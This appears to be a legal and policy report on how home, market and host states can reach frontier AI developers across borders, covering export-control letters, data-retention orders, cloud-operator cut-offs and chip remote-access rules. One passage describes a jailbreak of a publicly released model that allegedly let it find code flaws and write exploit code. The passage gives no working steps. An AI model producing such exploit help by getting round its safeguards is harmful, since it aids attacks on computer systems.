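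They advise companies to consider separating their computer systems so that foreign subsidiaries can reach only the data they need. An AI developer would have a sound security reason to do this, because fewer people could steal the weights. The separation would also make it harder for a regulator to obtain the weights through a sales office in Brussels.

#### When courts use the treaty route

Some courts do direct parties to the treaties. In March 2024, the California judge hearing Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie's dispute over a French winery ordered them to use the Hague Convention, after SISSE had given its opinion. A Scottish court authorised disclosure through the Convention in March 2025. Rouhette and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that courts are split, including within Britain.

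The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2021 without relying on a blocking statute. The Serious Fraud Office had demanded documents held abroad by KBR, an American engineering company with no fixed place of business in Britain. The court held that the statute behind the demand did not cover a foreign company's documents abroad, so investigators should use mutual legal assistance. In 2023, however, the Court of Appeal let the competition authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen. It read the Competition Act 1998 as applying abroad, partly because companies could otherwise avoid it by organising cartels from other countries. Parliament could prevent the same argument over an AI safety act by specifying whether the regulator's demands apply to foreign developers.

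A foreign government's intervention carries the most weight when the company cannot avoid it. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company was suing the United States to recover property seized during the Second World War. An American court ordered it to produce records held by a Swiss bank, but the Swiss authorities formally seized the records and forbade their release. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the order was valid, but held that the trial court could not dismiss the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. France has so far made no comparable seizure for OVHcloud or Renault, leaving them to rely on letters and expert opinions.

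### OpenAI's saved conversations

A court can create a conflict by ordering a company to keep data, even if it doesn't order disclosure. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright litigation between OpenAI and the *New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls would erase the evidence.

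The order covered conversations that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, but it now had to keep them for most consumer accounts, including those of people in Europe. It said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

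The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data and forbids companies to keep such data longer than necessary. It makes an exception for data that a company needs to bring or defend legal claims. OpenAI could use that exception for conversations relevant to the newspapers' case, but it is much harder to argue that it covers a Belgian teenager's deleted questions about homework. The GDPR also lets companies keep data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law, so an order from New York does not qualify.

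OpenAI complied with the American order. The company was already before Judge Wang, who could punish disobedience quickly, while a European regulator would first have had to investigate and decide whether the exception applied. No European authority appears to have fined OpenAI over the logs.

In October 2025 Judge Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, ended OpenAI's duty to save new conversations, with effect from 26 September. For about four and a half months, that duty had changed how long OpenAI kept conversations from users around the world. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside.

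A safety regulator might want a similar order after an incident, for example to stop a developer deleting conversations in which its model had helped someone attack a power grid. European users' deletion rights would be a weaker objection to an order covering only suspicious accounts. The American order caused so much conflict because nobody could tell in advance which of the deleted conversations mattered.

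### Making a prohibition harder to ignore

France may soon raise its penalties. According to Rouhette and colleagues, a bill submitted to the National Assembly on 3 March 2026 would allow fines of up to €5 million or 10 per cent of a company's turnover. It would also punish companies that fail to refer foreign demands to SISSE. Larger fines would give a foreign judge more hardship to weigh, but they may not change much in England or Ontario unless France also starts prosecuting.

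The EU is considering a way to pressure the foreign government instead of the company. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would limit the cloud services that public bodies can use for sensitive work. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) describes an exception for providers from approved "associated third countries". A country qualifies only if it has no measures that let it control a provider in ways that conflict with EU limits on foreign governments' access to data.

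Canada has been seeking this status, according to a leaked draft of a joint statement with the EU. If the Act passes in this form, the OVHcloud order could become an obstacle to obtaining it. Canadian cloud companies might then lose European government contracts because the RCMP did not want to send its request through the French authorities.

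## Can the developer's home state shut a model down worldwide?

A production order gives investigators a developer's records but does not stop its model from running. In June 2026 the United States government instead used an export control against two models made by the American developer Anthropic. An export control requires a government licence before specified goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. Within hours Anthropic had cut off every customer in the world, including Americans, whom the export control did not cover.

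Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that developers like it typically keep their weights on American servers and sell access over the internet. The Mythos case is therefore good evidence of how fast a home state can act against its own company, but it doesn't settle whether the same law would cover weights made in a foreign data centre.

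### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

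Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. Anthropic left them online, and at 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

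Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, but he did not order Anthropic to shut the models down.

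Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States, who could in theory have kept using Fable. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models stayed online. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing the new models when it also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

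The shutdown was thus worldwide as much because of Anthropic's customer records as because of the law. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). If it can identify its foreign customers next time, a similar order might cut off only them. That would be a strange result if the model were truly dangerous, because criminals in the United States could keep using it.

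Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to work on the model again. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Public access returned the next day.

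In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the final letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

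### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

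Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen were simple and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

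Anthropic has the better evidence, although most of it comes from its own tests. The government has published no evidence. In July, a congresswoman asked whether the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had done its own analysis, and the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

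Still, officials could not have known all this on the afternoon of 12 June. A credible company had warned them about a model, and Anthropic had described a less restricted version of that model as better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans. They could easily have defended a pause of a few days for testing, but an order with no time limit and no stated reason is harder to justify, particularly if hackers abroad could get the same help from Kimi.

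Other explanations have circulated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others suspect retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

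### How a letter became a shutdown

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President control exports for national security, mostly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether theirs needs a licence.

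BIS can impose a licence requirement without using the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter is known to have covered all foreign nationals.

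The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which is meant to stop people from taking sensitive knowledge back to their home countries. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a visiting French engineer in Boston, the regulations treat this as an export to France.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick's letter relied on. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

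The second provision is a poor match for the order. A model skilled at hacking would interest Chinese military intelligence, but the letter also cut off Canadian lawyers and British safety testers without explaining what they had to do with that risk. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised this point in their own letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

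Anthropic complied anyway. Wilful violations of the Act carry up to 20 years in prison, and the people who would have faced prosecution live and work in the United States. The company called the order disproportionate but negotiated instead of suing.

### Is using a model an export?

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. For the June order to be lawful, the Commerce Department has to show that this exchange exports the model, or "releases" it to the programmer.

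The department's past statements make that difficult. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not hand over source code or technology. The opinions were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that someone has not received technology just because they might be able to get at it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators think existing law does not cover it.

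The department's best reply is probably that selling access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model millions of questions and uses the answers to train a copy with some of the same abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Selling access to such a rival gradually gives away the technology. But a Canadian lawyer's drafting assistant does not distill the model, and the department would still need to explain why laborious copying counts as a release for AI models but not for object code.

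Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that working attack code Fable wrote for a foreigner might itself be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. This avoids the argument over access because the user receives the code. It would justify a rule against particular answers, and perhaps a temporary shutdown if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The Harvard essay objects that the letter controlled the models, not their answers, and never identified which controlled items the answers might help someone build.

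The critics have the stronger case on the published arguments. No court appears to have decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose Canadian programmers had lost access, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government could argue that the order's withdrawal leaves nothing to decide, and Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to reissue the order.

In the meantime, the threat is useful to the government even if the legal theory is wrong. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they do not take part. The administration completed its review framework in August, according to the Center for American Progress, which calls the result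 licensing in all but name. In October the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### Weights made in a foreign data centre

Suppose OpenAI trains its next frontier model in the Norwegian data centre at Narvik and never brings the weights to the United States. The Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same "is informed" letter that it sent Anthropic, but such a letter applies only to items that are "subject to" the export regulations, and a file made in Norway might not be.

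The regulations cover anything that meets any one of several tests. The first is whether the item is physically in the United States. The second is whether it is of American origin, so a machine made in Ohio is still covered after its buyer takes it to Brazil and wants to resell it to Iran.

Foreign-made items can also be covered because of what they contain. If a German company builds controlled American parts into a machine, the machine is covered once those parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. A similar calculation applies to foreign software and technology mixed with controlled American software and technology.

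The last test, the foreign direct product rule, is based on how the item was made. It covers certain foreign products that contain nothing American but are made with American technology, or in a factory that depends on it. In 2020 the United States used a version of this rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. BIS has to write a separate version for each kind of product it wants to control, so the rule does not automatically cover everything made with American tools.

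Nobody designed these tests for weights. The table applies them to the OpenAI model and to the ByteDance model trained in Malaysia.

| Test | OpenAI's weights at Narvik | ByteDance's weights in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Located in the United States | Not while they stay in Norway; a copy on an American server would be covered | Not unless ByteDance stores a copy there |
| American origin | Arguable, because staff in San Francisco would design and direct the training | Very unlikely |
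| Controlled American content | Possible if OpenAI started from controlled weights made in the United States | Unlikely |
| Direct product of American technology | Only if BIS has a version of the rule for weights | Only if BIS has a version of the rule for weights |

OpenAI's position is weakest on the question of where the model originates. The regulations do not specify where weights are made when engineers in California write the code and computers in Norway run the training. A judge might well regard the model as American, since nearly all the human work took place in San Francisco. On the other hand, the weights first came into existence when the chips in Norway computed them.

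The chips do not count under the content test because weights trained on Nvidia processors contain no part of a processor. Only a direct-product rule can make the chips count, and the United States briefly had one.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new direct-product rule would extend this control to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

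Almost every advanced AI chip fits that description, so the rule could have covered a large ByteDance model trained in Malaysia. In the text, BIS also told companies that rent out computing power to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train such a model for customers from certain countries.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department had merely told its staff to ignore it. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, however, describe the rule as already rescinded.

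When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the United States still had a control on sending model weights, including weights made abroad. He did not use it. It would not have solved his problem with the Canadian programmers, because it did not cover using the weights to answer questions.

The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). If the repeal was complete, it also removed the rule's control on model weights and the direct-product test that went with it. The other rule Washington announced that month took effect on 19 November, but its main provisions concern chips and remote access to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

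Without a direct-product rule for weights, the American claim over ByteDance's model is weak. A claim over OpenAI's Norwegian weights remains arguable, but if OpenAI also served its customers from Norway, the department would have to show both that the weights are subject to the regulations and that using them remotely counts as exporting them.

The department could improve its position quickly by replacing the Diffusion Rule with another interim final rule, which BIS can issue without first asking for public comments. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models with specified technical features in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Neither method would restore control over weights that a developer had already published, because the regulations generally exempt published technology and software.

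#### Controlling the company instead

The Export Control Reform Act also lets the President control certain activities of American persons, wherever they are, even if no American item is involved. These activities include support for foreign military intelligence services and for weapons of mass destruction. If officials feared that OpenAI's Norwegian model would help a foreign army's hackers, they could regulate OpenAI's activities without having to settle where the weights were made. The power would be much less suited to a general safety problem, such as a model that deceives its users.

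The President also has emergency economic powers. The Treasury uses them for sanctions, which already bar some cloud services from going to Russia. The Harvard essay treats these powers as an even weaker basis for the June order than export control, partly because Congress has excluded "informational materials" from them. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials.

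These gaps in the law matter less for OpenAI than they would for a foreign company. OpenAI's headquarters and most of its senior staff are in the United States, so if the US government told it to stop serving a model from Narvik, it would probably comply before contesting the order, as Anthropic did. The same order sent to ByteDance in Beijing would not have that effect, even if a new direct-product rule clearly covered its weights.

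### California, New York and a suit to stop development

American states are home jurisdictions too, and two have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

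If Anthropic trained a model in Norway, these duties would hardly change. California courts, like federal ones, presume that statutes do not apply outside their territory. But a Californian company can publish a framework and report an incident from its own office, so the state would not need to regulate anything in Norway.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York. A model trained in Malaysia and sold to New Yorkers is therefore covered. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

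Neither law lets officials shut down a model. California can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but neither state has a licensing system that would let it withdraw a model. California's attorney general can also use other laws, and has sued OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents, according to a headline by Derek Johnson on the news site CyberScoop.

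The federal government may try to override these state laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 asked for federal legislation to replace state AI rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It also told the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws she considers unconstitutional, and Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) describes a litigation group set up to do this. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Neither appears to have happened yet.

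*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) would be an obstacle if the federal government argued that state rules wrongly burden companies elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban. A state may set conditions on what people sell within its borders even when producers elsewhere have to change their methods, and similar reasoning could support a safety condition on AI models. A developer that trained its model abroad could also argue that the state was interfering in foreign affairs.

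On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. They want the court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they rely on the company leaders' own warnings that AI could endanger humanity.

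An injunction would be a more complete shutdown than Lutnick's letter, because it could bind the companies regardless of their customers' nationality. A court can also order a company before it to stop doing something abroad, and punish it at home if it refuses. But the suit will be hard to win, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, and nobody has yet lost either to the feared catastrophe.

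Training abroad might also give the companies a defence. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), workers from other states used the same law to claim unpaid overtime for work outside California. The California Supreme Court held that the law did not cover them, even though Oracle had decided in California to classify its staff as exempt from overtime. A developer training in Norway could likewise argue that a decision made in San Francisco is not enough for the law to apply. The plaintiffs would have to show that the unlawful conduct itself, not just the planning, took place in California.

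### China's hold on its developers

China has at least as much practical power over ByteDance as the United States has over Anthropic. Li (2026) says in *AI's new gatekeepers* that both governments have been tightening their control of frontier models. But China's 2023 measures on generative AI would not apply if ByteDance trained a model in Malaysia and offered it only outside China.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 might apply instead. Like the American system, it covers technology as well as goods, and it treats a Chinese company's transfer of a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. In 2020 Chinese officials also added some kinds of AI, including systems that recommend content to users, to a separate list of technologies subject to export restrictions. That addition gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. If ByteDance's engineers sent restricted training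 methods from Beijing to Malaysia, they could need a licence before training began.

China has also started to copy the American tests for foreign-made products. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare-earth technology would need a Chinese licence. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with the United States. A similar rule could cover weights that ByteDance produced abroad with Chinese know-how, although the announcement did not concern AI models.

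Manus is the clearest recent example of Chinese power over an AI company that had moved abroad. Its Chinese founders built an AI agent that carries out long tasks such as research and programming, and they moved the business to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China.

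In April, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of a company and told the parties to undo it. The agency acted under China's security review system for foreign investment, although the company was based in Singapore. It is unclear how completely the parties have separated.

The Manus decision was about who could own the company, not whether its product was safe, and Manus had built its agent largely on other developers' models. Beijing has not publicly ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw a frontier model worldwide. If it gave ByteDance such an order, the company's lawyers might find no provision that clearly covered a model trained in Malaysia for foreign customers. But ByteDance's executives and most of its engineers are in China, where officials can stop them from leaving, so they would take a considerable personal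 risk by refusing.

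## Can a state act through the cloud company or the chips?

China can pressure ByteDance through its executives, but the United States lacks similar leverage over them. ByteDance still needs other companies' machines and chips to train a frontier model, however, and many of those companies are subject to US law. A government can therefore try to control a foreign developer through the operator that rents it computing power, or by attaching conditions to chip sales.

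### Orders to the operator

A French developer that rents machines in Finland from Microsoft may see no reason to obey an American regulator. But Microsoft is an American company, so the United States could require it to keep records of large training runs and check who its customers are, even in Finland. It could also require Microsoft to close a particular account, which the company's engineers could do from an office near Seattle.

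American law already contains parts of such a system. Sanctions require American operators to cut off people and companies that the Treasury names. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule. A bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

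None of these measures would let an official close an account just because a model had failed a safety test. Sanctions come closest, but the President must first declare an emergency over a foreign threat. That requirement is much easier to meet for a hostile hacking group than for a careless French start-up. For routine supervision, Congress would have to pass a statute and specify that it covers American operators' work abroad.

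The home state's claim is weaker if the operator owns the foreign data centre through a local subsidiary, because the subsidiary is legally a company of the host state. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the judges appointed a temporary administrator, who carried out the contract. In 1982 a Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite an American embargo. The court held that the parent's nationality did not entitle the United States to regulate a Dutch company.

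A Finnish court could try the same thing with a data centre, but it would be harder. Fruehauf's French factory could build trailers without help from its parent company in Detroit, whereas a Microsoft data centre depends on software updates and login systems that the parent company controls. An administrator might therefore take charge of the building and its machines and still be unable to run the service.

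### The 775-project study

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power governments could reach through operators. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries with the AI search tool Perplexity, then checked the sources themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion.

They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. To identify operators, they started with a list of well-known cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and OVH, and checked what each one did in each project.

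| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they tend to run the largest ones. To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues added an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54 per cent of computing capacity is in the United States. That leaves 46 per cent abroad, and they assumed that American companies operate 48 per cent of it:

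0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this estimate, the United States has a legal basis for regulating about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects raises the share to about 80 per cent. Most of this capacity is on American territory, and foreign data centres with American operators add only 22 percentage points.

The estimate's largest weakness is that 36 per cent of the investment has no known operator. The calculation treats all of that investment as outside American reach, but if American companies ran all of it, the total would rise to 93 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, because China's data centres are poorly documented and probably have few American operators.

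The study also uses money as a proxy for computing power, although land, labour and chips cost different amounts in different countries. Some of the planned data centres may never open, and the data stop in 2024, before the large Abu Dhabi campus was announced. Synergy's 54 per cent is also biased because it covers "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites of the biggest internet companies, many of which are American. The United States can probably reach most of the world's computing capacity in this way, but the exact percentage means little. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that its success then depends on whether the operator cooperates and how the host country reacts.

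### When Microsoft cuts off a customer

Several incidents in 2025 showed how a cut-off works. On 18 July the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the software and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

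Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month, before the court ruled. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about keeping the services running.

The pressure on Microsoft came from the EU, where it does a great deal of business. Its home state had not asked for any of this. A market state can therefore also act through an operator that has enough business to lose there.

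In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Some people took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the whole court. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. This leaves some doubt about who decided to disconnect him. Either way, an official working in the Netherlands lost his Microsoft account because of American sanctions.

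Operators can also cut off customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the story. An operator may therefore learn enough from its own records to act, even if it cannot read the customer's files. But the newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

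An operator that obeys one government's order can break another's law. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank with a branch in Hamburg. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a termination that breaks the statute can be void, even if no American official has demanded it. But it told the German court to consider how much the company might lose, and Deutsche Telekom's group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

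The Blocking Statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex. If the US government told Microsoft to close the French developer's account in Finland, the statute would not help the developer unless the EU had added the relevant American law to the annex.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

Aolani is not an American company, so the United States cannot give it orders on the basis of nationality. It may still have authority over the chips in Aolani's Malaysian cluster. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had processor information. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but a foreign direct product rule keeps advanced ones under American export controls wherever they go.

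Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. But for years Chinese companies could still use the same chips by renting them abroad. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how they reportedly turned to data centres in South-East Asia, where the hardware could legally operate.

In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to take the trained model's weights home. The chips never left Malaysia, so the usual controls on sending them to China did not stop the plan.

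American officials first tightened the rules on buying chips. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they operated elsewhere. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A Chinese company now needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a site in Malaysia, but it could still rent them from someone else.

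Licences for sales to China itself already had conditions on remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The buyer must also check its own customers. An American licence can therefore impose duties on a Chinese cloud company that has no other connection to the United States.

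#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to deal with rentals more directly through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The House had also passed an earlier version in 2024, which failed in the Senate. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the new bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The administration issued its own rule in November.

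### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. It covers customers whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, so ByteDance could not avoid it by signing the rental contract through a Singapore subsidiary.

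Without the new statute, BIS has no clear power over a person who only uses a chip through the internet, so the rule controls transfers of the chip. The export regulations define an "in-country transfer" to include a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. If Aolani has been renting its machines to a Malaysian bank and starts renting them to ByteDance, that can count as a transfer even though the chips haven't moved.

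A data centre crosses the threshold when the access it provides exceeds 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia B200 scores about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them would reach the threshold. Any five of the 500 systems in the Malaysian plan would exceed it. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one.

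The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It makes an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter files reports. The table shows how the two requirements would apply in Malaysia.

| Event | American licence? |
|---|---|
| Aolani imports more advanced chips | Yes |
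| Microsoft imports the same chips for its own data centre | Generally no, unless it will give Chinese companies access above the limit |
| Aolani moves its chips to Indonesia, or sells them to a Thai company | Yes |
| Aolani starts renting the cluster to ByteDance to train a model | Yes |
| Aolani was already renting it to ByteDance before the rule | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
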